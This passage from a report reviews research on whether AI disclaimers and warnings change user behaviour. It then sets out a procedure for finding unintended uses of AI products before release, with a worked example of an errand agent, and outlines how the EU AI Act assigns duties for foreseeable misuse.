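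Suppose a chatbot warns 1,000 people to check its answers with a professional. The rates below are invented, and each applies only to people who passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Share who pass | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 50% | 500 |
| Understand it | 80% | 400 |
| Believe it | 70% | 280 |
| Act on it | 60% | 168 |

Multiplying the rates gives the share who comply:

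0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168

Only about 17% of users comply, though at least half of the people who reach each stage pass it. If the company made the warning impossible to miss, compliance would double to 34%. Even if 90% of people passed each stage, about a third of users would not comply.

Bigger type or a pop-up window can help people notice a warning, but some people in the earlier cases may have noticed the warning and still not followed it. Detective Bussa could have read the notice on Williams's match and misunderstood it. Doctors can understand the limits of NarxCare's scores and still be afraid to act on that knowledge.

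Experience also affects whether people believe a warning. Someone who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot has some reason to doubt a warning about the next one. People are more likely to look for and read warnings on products they think are dangerous, and a chatbot that helps plan holidays does not seem dangerous.

### Who reads manuals and terms of service

Blackler, Gomez and colleagues found in *Life is too short to RTFM* (2016) that most people do not read manuals. They surveyed 170 people about consumer products over seven years and studied 15 in more depth through diaries and interviews, according to Helppier's *Users prefer learning from their mistakes than reading product documentation* (2020).

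Those results rely on self-reports. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, measured behaviour by asking 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its privacy policy would have taken an average adult about half an hour to read, but 74% of participants skipped it by choosing a quick way to join, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms let NameDrop share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and take a user's first-born child as payment, but 98% of participants missed these clauses.

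In a follow-up, 77.6% of participants agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, according to York University's news site YFile, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Participants had little to lose and may have trusted the researchers, so they may have read less carefully than they would in real life. But if only 2% of people notice a clause and the other rates in the earlier example stay the same, about 7 in 1,000 will comply with it. OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is in this kind of document.

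### Disclaimers in chatbots' medical answers

A user is more likely to notice a warning in the answer itself. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested how often models include one. The study put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. It counted only statements like "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

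The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. That model included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, even though a wrong answer about drugs can poison someone. The researchers reported a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025. That average is hard to reconcile with their finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from that year, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays.

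They accessed the models through developer APIs, so they did not count notices that consumer apps show around the conversation. ChatGPT's app, for instance, has displayed the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", which *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* used in an experiment.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* and found it in 97% of 908 answers from four models. Grok 3, which was in both studies, never included a disclaimer in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second told the user to see a professional. Models had therefore mainly stopped stating that they are not doctors, while advice to consult one remained common.

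Advice to see a professional may be too common to be useful. Reis and colleagues rated 77 of their 227 patient questions as suitable for self-care at home or waiting. Four models gave a total of 308 answers to these questions. Only 27 answers in the whole study did not suggest a professional, so even if all 27 were among these 308, at least 91% of the answers to the mildest questions suggested one. The models used more urgent wording for more urgent questions, but a user has to compare many answers to learn the difference between "see a doctor" and "see a doctor now".

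Disclaimers may not be a reliable sign of which answers are dangerous. In a test on ten eye emergencies, *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no linear relationship between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. The frequency of disclaimers also varies with the type of question. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of newer models and back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images.

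### Experiments with general warnings

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a warning changes behaviour. They gave 400 people in the United States difficult logic questions from the law school entrance test. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong about half the time.

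Participants each received one of four versions of the advice, assigned at random. One was plain, one added a sentence reminding the user to verify the information, one highlighted the words with the lowest model confidence, and one gave the reasoning but left the user to work out the answer. The results below cover cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
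|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

The useful measure is how often people follow right advice compared with wrong advice. With plain advice, people followed right advice 66% of the time and wrong advice 56% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. With the disclaimer, the rates were 71% and 44%, a ratio of about 1.6. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount. The other two versions made people reject more wrong advice, but seemed to make them reject more right advice too. No version significantly changed how many questions people finally got right.

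In a second task, where participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, none of the versions improved the ratio. Each participant answered only two questions of each type, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still heed the disclaimer after seeing it many times. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they should have checked.

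In this experiment, one added sentence changed what people did on the logic questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) is too pessimistic about those questions when it calls the experiment the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

Other studies give less reason for optimism:

- Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer in different places or none at all. Its position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the question was a poor measure. A few participants thought a disclaimer made the AI seem honest, which is a plausible way for one to backfire, but the evidence consists of their comments.
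- *But it sounded confident* tested medical advice on members of the public. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion, depending on the symptoms described. Whether the advice was accurate had a much stronger effect on their trust.
- *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants received an instruction to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. The instruction helped in one, made no difference in another and seemed to make performance slightly worse in the other two.

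A general reminder that an AI system can be wrong doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. If it makes them 10% less likely to believe any given answer, they will reject some good advice along with some bad, and whether they benefit depends on how often the system is wrong.

### Warnings about a particular answer

A warning that appears only with doubtful answers could avoid that problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research finding that users rely less on wrong answers when a chatbot begins with "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the phrasing.

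Marking which parts of an AI's answer are uncertain can backfire. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them spot errors. Marking uncertain relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking and assumed that anything unmarked was safe.

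Links to sources should make answers easier to check, but they may also make wrong answers more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested right and wrong answers with and without sources and explanations. Explanations increased trust in both kinds of answer, while sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 doctors, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI assistance. They adopted right advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the doctors judged for themselves which citations supported an answer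 and may have been more generous to answers they already found convincing.

The most encouraging result comes from Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Some of the doctors also saw an ordinary kind of warning, which stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case showing how accurate three other language models had rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

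The traffic light showed which recommendations needed a second look. It probably accounts for most of the benefit, though the trial did not test the two parts separately. It may work less well outside the trial, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, which gave the other models a good chance of detecting them. If all four models had learned the same mistake, the light would wrongly show green.

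### Making users stop and think

Designers can also require users to complete a step, such as giving their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call these steps *cognitive forcing functions* and borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people disliked the most effective versions, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts.

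Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may most need a prompt to think.

Doctors who commit to a diagnosis before seeing an AI's opinion do not necessarily do better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's opinion either at the start of a case or after writing down their own. Those who decided first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using ordinary resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

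Deciding first may still help when the AI gives bad advice, but the researchers planted no errors to test this. When the AI is usually right, a step that protects independent judgment also preserves people's mistakes. The AI's analysis was supposed to be independent too, but doctors in the second group, who decided first, pasted their own answers in with the case, and the researchers saw signs that these influenced the analysis.

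Everyone in Bo's experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, including those who got it with nothing added. That group still followed wrong advice 56% of the time when it contradicted their first answer. Requiring a first answer can therefore leave a lot of over-reliance in place. The experiment doesn't show how much over-reliance the requirement prevented, because no group saw the advice immediately.

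The drawbacks for users are clearer than the benefits. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs with ordinary ChatGPT, with six chatbots designed to be harder to use, and without AI. One chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid its reply after 15 seconds, and a third asked users to draft their own response first. All six increased workload and made people feel that the writing was more their own. On average, writing with them also took longer than writing without AI. The 20-word rule added 3.4 minutes to a task that took 3.2 minutes with ordinary ChatGPT.

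Some people found ways around the rules. One reached the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies back into the prompt. Chen and Gero measured effort, memory and ownership, but not whether people caught errors, so their study gives more evidence about the drawbacks of such steps than about their benefits.

Users may also give up on good advice if it takes too much work. On the jar task, leaving the answer implicit cut the share of people who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, even though they only had to finish a simple calculation. If a general chatbot has a tiresome safeguard, users will probably switch to a product without one.

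### Careless users or self-protective providers

Tesla and OpenAI both argued in court that a user had ignored clear instructions. Users can be careless. The person who typed repeated letters made an effort to avoid a minor request. It is fair to hold people responsible for dismissing a warning they have read.

But even a careful person could not read everything companies ask them to. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch estimate that NameDrop's two documents would take at least 44 minutes to read, so someone who joined 20 similar services would need about 15 hours. They also found that people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms. Writing about a later study, Obar argues that service providers share the blame because they design sign-up screens with a button that lets people agree without opening the policy, which makes ignoring it the easiest choice.

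Providers may also write warnings mainly to limit their liability. A company can point to a warning in court even if hardly anyone read it, so it has little reason to find out whether the warning works. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that medical disclaimers depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the patient's complaint. The paper suggests these disclaimers may protect companies' legal and commercial interests but are unlikely to improve users' health when companies apply them so inconsistently.

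Fear of lawsuits does not fully explain how companies use disclaimers, though. "I am not a doctor" is easy to add, and a company concerned only with liability would presumably have kept it in every medical answer, but Sharma and colleagues found that companies had not. Companies may think their terms of use already protect them, or that repeated disclaimers annoy customers, but outsiders cannot confirm either motive without internal documents.

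Carelessness and poor instructions can both contribute to the same accident, but the experiments suggest that providers bear much of the responsibility. In Qazi's experiment, doctors did better work when they got a better cue, so character alone does not explain the mistakes they made without it. A provider that knows almost nobody reads a document cannot reasonably rely on it to prevent harm, even if the document is useful in court.

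### When instructions do help

People are more likely to follow an instruction to check an AI's output when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. A reminder to look up a case is more useful to a lawyer with a legal database subscription, who can do it in a minute, than to someone without access.

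Professionals can also recognise some bad answers, although expertise protects them only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the drop in accuracy may be larger than a real product would cause.

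Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six cases. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower than the others. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

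Shorter training has shown some promise with schoolchildren. After a brief workshop on AI, pupils managed their use of a chatbot better in a science task, according to *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026). But the researchers tested them only two days later, in one school, and did not assign them to the workshop at random.

Employers can repeat training, require a specific check and find out whether staff have done it. Detroit's settlement, for example, requires supervisors to approve warrant requests. A chatbot company can tell a user at home to see a doctor, but it can't make sure that they go.

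## Finding unintended uses before release

A company that sells to people at home can't rely on a supervisor to enforce its instructions, so its best chance to prevent an unintended use is before release, while it can still change the product. The most direct advice for AI developers is in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), written to supplement NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework. Microsoft's *Types of harm* adds questions about what could go wrong. Makers of medical devices and cars also have older methods that suit AI well.

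### The procedure

Put together, these methods make one procedure:

1. State the intended purpose, including who should use the system and under what conditions.
2. List who will have access to it and what they will want from it.
3. Generate uses outside the purpose that those people might try.
4. Trace each use to a harm and to the person who would suffer it.
5. Rate the harm.
6. Choose a control.
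7. Watch real use after release, and add whatever turns up to the list.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a mixed group of product developers, user-experience designers, and policy and ethics staff search for possible uses. Security staff would look for misuse, and marketing and sales staff would look for other beneficial uses. The group can brainstorm, read about how people use similar systems and study competitors' products. It should begin while the company is still planning the product, look for misuse again at every later stage, and repeat the search at least once a year.

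Good-faith unintended uses can turn up in a search for beneficial uses or in a search for misuse. A man asking a chatbot about his sick dog is attempting a beneficial use that the company may not have planned, while a lawyer who files unchecked citations is misusing the chatbot by accident. But the checklists that Barrett and colleagues recommend for finding misuse come largely from cybersecurity, and they cite OpenAI's advice to developers to "think like an adversary". A team that follows this advice will find deliberate attacks more readily than good-faith uses. To find good-faith uses, it also has to consider how a tired customer who trusts the product would use it.

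Microsoft's questions help find unintended uses because they start from harms. One is, "How might people rely on this technology to keep them safe?" Another is whether there are alternative uses that nobody has tested. The examples include a person relying on a chatbot instead of a trained counsellor, and face recognition misidentifying someone in a police investigation. These are close to what happened to Adam Raine and Robert Williams, respectively.

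Microsoft rates a harm by its severity, its likelihood, how many people it could reach and how often it would recur. SCSP, an American technology policy group, rates emotional or psychological harm from 1 to 5, giving a 5 if the developer has not systematically and successfully dealt with unwanted uses and extensions of the system's scope. This score depends on the developer's safeguards, so by itself it does not show how bad the harm would be if one failed. Rating the harm with and without safeguards would show both how bad it could be and how much the safeguards reduce it.

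Medical device makers carry out a *use-related risk analysis*, in which they break the use of a device into small tasks and ask how a person might get each one wrong and what would follow. With an infusion pump, a nurse might enter 50 instead of 5.0 and give ten times the dose. The US Food and Drug Administration looks mainly at how severe the harm could be, because it is hard to estimate how often people will make a particular mistake. The maker then watches typical users try the most critical tasks in a simulated setting. Bean's experiment on medical advice resembled this test, but the chatbots were already on the market.

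The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing in the car has broken, but the system is limited in what it can perceive or do. This includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team already knows about them. They reduce the known hazards and test in varied conditions to discover unknown ones. Using Tesla's Autopilot on a two-lane rural road was a known hazard, since the manual excluded such roads. Sorting scenarios this way keeps a team from treating its list as complete, because the team must also gather evidence about what the list leaves out.

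### Why changing the design comes first

Safety engineers use controls in a fixed order. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, puts changing the design first, adding protective measures second and informing users last. Machinery standards use much the same order. For Autopilot, a geofence would be a design change, a camera that checks where the driver is looking would be a protective measure, and the manual informs users.

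The controls are ordered by how much they depend on the user. A geofence works even if the driver is tired, has never opened the manual or disagrees with the rule. A camera works only if it detects inattention in time and the driver responds, and a warning depends entirely on the driver.

Suppose that 10,000 drivers a month would otherwise use a feature on an excluded road without paying attention. A geofence that works 90% of the time leaves 1,000 of them. A camera that corrects 80% of those leaves 200. If 17% of the rest heed a warning, as in the earlier chatbot example, 166 remain. With the warning alone, 8,300 would remain.

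Design changes can also remove good uses, for example by making a chatbot refuse to discuss any symptoms. The standards allow for this by letting a maker use a weaker control where a stronger one is not practicable. But the order of controls prevents a company from starting with a sentence in its terms of use just because that is the cheapest option.

Barrett and colleagues point out that reducing a risk is easier and cheaper before anyone has marketed or deployed the system, which gives a company reason to look for unintended uses early. A team that waits until a week before launch to consider them may only have time to write a warning.

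### A worked example: an agent that runs errands

Consumer agents are a good test of the procedure because they take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Such agents are also becoming more common. Among AI products collected from the website Product Hunt, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) found that autonomous agents made up 1.0% of those from before November 2024 and 18.0% of those added since.

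Suppose a company plans an AI agent for household errands, such as comparing prices, ordering groceries, booking tables and writing routine email. Its marketing staff suggest the slogan "Hand over your to-do list". A to-do list can include a tax return or a quarrel with a landlord, so the company must either change the slogan or accept that the agent's intended purpose is much wider than errands.

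Next, the team lists who will have access. Besides the subscriber, the list might include a partner who shares the account, a daughter who manages her father's affairs, and a self-employed plumber who keeps work and home in one inbox. They will want to save time and, especially, to avoid the tasks they dread.

The table gives five illustrative uses the team might find. The ratings are guesses that assume no controls, and nothing in the table describes Dots or any other real product.

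| Unintended use | Harm | Likelihood | Severity | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A daughter has the agent buy her father's medicines | He takes the wrong drug or a double dose | Medium | Very high | Block medicine purchases, except repeat orders through his pharmacy |
| A tenant lets the agent handle a dispute with a landlord | It admits a debt or agrees that the tenant will move out | High | High | Hold any message that admits fault, accepts terms or promises money |
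| A plumber has the agent pay the invoices in his inbox | It pays a fraudulent one | High | Medium | Allow payments only to payees he has already approved |
| An employee connects a work email account | Clients' private details reach outsiders | High | Medium | Refuse accounts that an employer manages, unless the employer agrees |
| A user has the agent trade shares overnight | The user loses savings | Low | High | Give the agent no access to trading sites |

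If the team ranked the uses by severity, as device makers tend to, it would deal with the medicines first even though the dispute is more likely. The team can make a rough estimate to judge whether the dispute also deserves attention. If a million people have the agent, 2% of them use it in a dispute each year, and it makes a costly concession in one dispute out of 200, about 100 people a year will be harmed.

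It would be better for the agent to send routine emails by itself and hold only the risky ones for the tenant's approval. If the tenant had to approve every email, then after 50 harmless ones they would probably approve the next without reading it. The software that sorts the emails will miss some risky ones, so the company could also delay each reply to the landlord by an hour to give the tenant a chance to cancel it.

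An agent leaves a record of each purchase and email, which gives its provider an advantage over a chatbot company. The provider could count how often users cancel an order the agent placed or contradict an email it sent within a day, and look for patterns. The record also contains details of people's private lives, so the provider has to decide how much of it staff may read.

### Tools that suggest uses and harms

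Thinking of the uses may be the hardest part of the procedure. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool meant to help with this, and the difficulty participants mentioned most was imagining how people would use a feature.

Farsight works inside the software developers use to write prompts for a language model. It shows them news reports of related incidents, and a language model suggests uses, the people each use would affect and the harms they might suffer. For a feature that detects toxic text, Farsight suggested that an HR department might use the feature to screen job applicants, a plausible unintended use that surprised many study participants.

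The 42 participants worked at Google and had experience writing prompts. Each listed possible harms from an email summariser without help, then used one of three aids to list harms from a toxicity detector, then listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. People who used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who used a simpler version of it named 3.00 more. Those who used a written guide combining Microsoft's harms modelling with a published list of harms named 0.14 fewer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some of them.

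Farsight also changed how people looked for harms. At first most began with ways the software could fail, but afterwards more began with who would use it and for what. That shift probably matters more than the extra two or three harms, because a team that thinks only about failures will miss harm from a system that works. But the second test came in the same session as the first, so nobody knows whether the habit lasts.

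Seven raters scored how likely and severe each harm was, and the scores were not detectably higher after any of the aids. But the raters barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. All seven had experience with responsible AI work, so a product team's ratings are unlikely to be more consistent. Ratings can help a team start discussing what to fix first, but a low score is a weak reason to drop a use from consideration.

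An older tool, AHA! (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), starts from the system's mistakes. It pairs each kind of mistake with each person it might affect and begins a sentence about the possible harm, for example to a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejected. Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 finished these sentences for five scenarios, producing 4,113 examples, of which only 7% were meaningless or irrelevant. The crowd workers and GPT-3 found about the same number of kinds of harm, but together they found more than either did alone. All nine experts interviewed saw sensible harms that they would probably have missed, though several worried about having to review so many.

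AHA! covers harms from a system's mistakes, so it can miss harms from a system that works as intended. The researchers also specified exactly how an organisation would use each system's predictions. In early trials without this detail, both the crowd and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses instead of harmful consequences. Those answers were unhelpful for the experiment, but they would be useful to a team looking for unintended uses.

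ExploreGen is closer to what such a team needs, because it lists possible uses of a technology and sorts them by risk level under the AI Act. For face recognition, it produced 138 uses and missed only 3 of the 75 that a review of research papers had found. This comparison tests whether it can find uses people have already written about, which is easier than finding new ones. Compliance staff liked the list, but developers found it harder to fit into their work because someone else usually chooses the use before they start.

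*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops in which 54 people discussed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating kidneys, with or without AI assistance. For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas about benefits, risks and remedies, and raters judged the ideas more plausible and easier to apply. For the kidney system, the quality of the ideas hardly improved. People's own ideas tended to be about whole systems and the longer term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or could not do.

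This is a serious gap, because several of the harms described above arose from the organisation around the software. A model that concentrates on technical weaknesses could easily miss a target that makes staff treat a nursing-care forecast as a limit. Participants also said they became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short. A team should therefore make its own list first and then use a model to extend it, as many participants preferred to do.

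Tang and colleagues' tool, RiskLens, searches 2,034 past incidents for ones relevant to a new product. In 86.2% of comparisons, GPT-4o rated the incident RiskLens chose as more relevant than the one found by a simpler search for similar wording. GPT-4o had also rated the examples used to train RiskLens, so the tool may partly have learned that model's preferences, although human ratings of 50 comparisons mostly matched GPT-4o's. RiskLens failed on a product that helps companies make urgent decisions. It returned a complaint about ChatGPT's use of personal data, while the simpler search found the naviHealth case, which came from a different industry but also involved people acting on automated advice.

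The 21 people who tried RiskLens rated their own risk plans higher afterwards. The study had no control group, so they might have improved their plans just by spending another hour on them.

None of these tests shows that a tool prevented any harm. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they are usable or effective. The forms that companies fill in to assess a system's impact have the same problem. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) had teams in a classroom try three such forms on imaginary chatbots, and concluded only that the forms could help people imagine and reduce harms. A harder test would give a tool a product's pre-launch description and count how many of the unintended uses reported later it could predict. The tool's language model would need to have been trained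 before the product launched, because otherwise its training data might include those reports.

### Model cards and restrictive licences

A developer who has found an unintended use can warn others about it in a *model card*, a short document that describes a model and its intended uses, and often lists uses that are out of scope. Model cards are mainly useful to companies that build products on someone else's model, but those companies need more than a list of out-of-scope uses. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a recruitment system built on an outside developer's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that the developer may not supply the technical information the bank needs to meet its duties under the AI Act, such as managing risks.

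Some licences turn the list into a legal condition. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, forbids using it to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Anyone who shares the model must pass on the restrictions too.

There is little evidence on how well people comply with restrictions on using a model. Once someone has downloaded it, its developer generally cannot see what they do with it. Some people also drop the restrictions when they republish a model or build it into an application, so the next user may never learn about them. The closest comparison is with the police officers who ignored their departments' rules on face recognition matches. Those officers worked for the organisation that had made the rules, so they had much more reason to fear being caught than a stranger who downloads a model.

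A company that runs a model on its own servers is in a stronger position than one that releases it for download, because it can look for forbidden uses and close accounts. OpenAI published a list of unacceptable uses for GPT-3, which Barrett and colleagues recommend as an example for other developers. Such a list can guide these safeguards. In the licence for a downloadable model, it is closer to a warning, and so belongs at the bottom of the order of controls.

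### When there are too many uses to list

The main objection to this procedure is that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose system. If people in each of 200 occupations brought 50 kinds of task to a chatbot, there would be 10,000 combinations before anyone considered the users' age, health or state of mind. One of Wang's participants said that "often you don't find out the edge cases until you actually work with it".

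The task is more manageable if the team groups uses by the kind of harm they could cause. The errand agent has countless possible uses, but it can do damage mainly by spending money, sending a message or exposing private information. A spending cap limits the loss from an overnight share trade and from a purchase that nobody on the team imagined. Grouping works less well for a chatbot, because its only action is to write text, which people can use for almost anything.

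Releasing a system in stages can reveal some of the uses the list missed. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing a small version first and larger ones over the following months. Suppose one user in 10,000 will use a new product in a dangerous way. A trial with 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including such a user. A trial with 30,000 people has about a 95% chance, and puts three people at risk on average. Releasing the product to 10 million people at once would put about 1,000 at risk before anyone had seen the problem.

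A trial can still miss harm because the first users may differ from later ones, as they probably did when OpenAI offered Dots to its higher-paying subscribers before opening it to people on a $20 plan. A trial of a few weeks would also miss harm that develops slowly. In his first few weeks on ChatGPT, Adam Raine would have looked like any other student asking about homework. A company also cannot take back copies of a model that people have downloaded if a later stage of the release goes badly.

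The objection is also weaker in the cases that have reached the courts, because the companies had already thought of many of the uses. Tesla had recorded George McGee's strikeouts and OpenAI had flagged Adam's messages, but neither company had arranged for these warning signs to trigger an effective response.

A company that monitors its product should therefore decide before release what numbers will trigger action and who has the authority to act. Barrett and colleagues also recommend giving staff and outsiders a way to report misuse and protecting those who do. For the errand agent, the company might decide that after ten complaints in a month about unwanted concessions, it will stop the agent from answering landlords until someone has read the cases and changed the design.

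## How EU law divides responsibility for unintended use

EU law will require companies to look for unintended uses of some AI systems before release. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out what providers and deployers must do to prevent harm. The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays for an injury afterwards. Under both laws, a company's responsibility can extend to uses it did not intend but could reasonably have foreseen, but the two laws cover different products and losses.

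### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Most of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components in products, such as lifts, that EU law already regulates and that need an outside safety assessment. The rest are systems that their provider intends for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or the kind of face search that police run.

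The high-risk list depends on intended purpose, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it about chest pain or tell it about suicidal thoughts. The Act mostly does not apply directly to driver-assistance software, because cars have their own EU safety legislation. Lawmakers plan to add matching requirements to that legislation.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to safety components from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

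Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their provider significantly changes the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that bought a face recognition system in 2026 could therefore use it until August 2030 before these duties applied.

### What a provider has to foresee

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, gives the legal definitions of *intended purpose* and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. These add to the meanings given earlier by specifying that a system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, and that foreseeable misuse can result from interaction with other AI systems as well as from human behaviour.

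Recital 65, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, describes such misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour". The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, lists the term among core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines unclearly. This creates real uncertainty for a new product, but a provider's own records will sometimes remove it. For example, George McGee's 23 strikeouts in three months made his inattention predictable to Tesla.

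Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify the risks of intended use, estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and revise its assessment using data collected after the system goes on the market. It must then reduce the risks in the order safety engineers use, starting with the design and ending with information and training. A company that sells face search software to police, for instance, might make the software reject blurred images, require a second examiner to approve each match, and teach detectives what a match means.

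The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. According to Recital 65, a provider does not have to give the system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, though the recital encourages this where appropriate. The testing rules require consistent performance for the intended purpose and do not mention misuse.

Article 9 is also untidily drafted. It requires providers to adopt measures against the risks identified in its first step, which covers only intended use, so a provider could argue that it has to estimate the risks of misuse but not reduce them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the recital, which calls for measures against the risks of both intended use and misuse, or with a later paragraph of the article, which refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated.

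Article 13 requires clear and complete instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, anything that may reduce that accuracy, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must also help deployers interpret the output. The report on Robert Williams's match left out the similarity score and the other candidates. Instructions that met this standard would have explained to Detroit's police what those details meant.

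Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The provider describes the oversight measures in the instructions, and the deployer must provide the staff to carry them out.

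### What a deployer has to do

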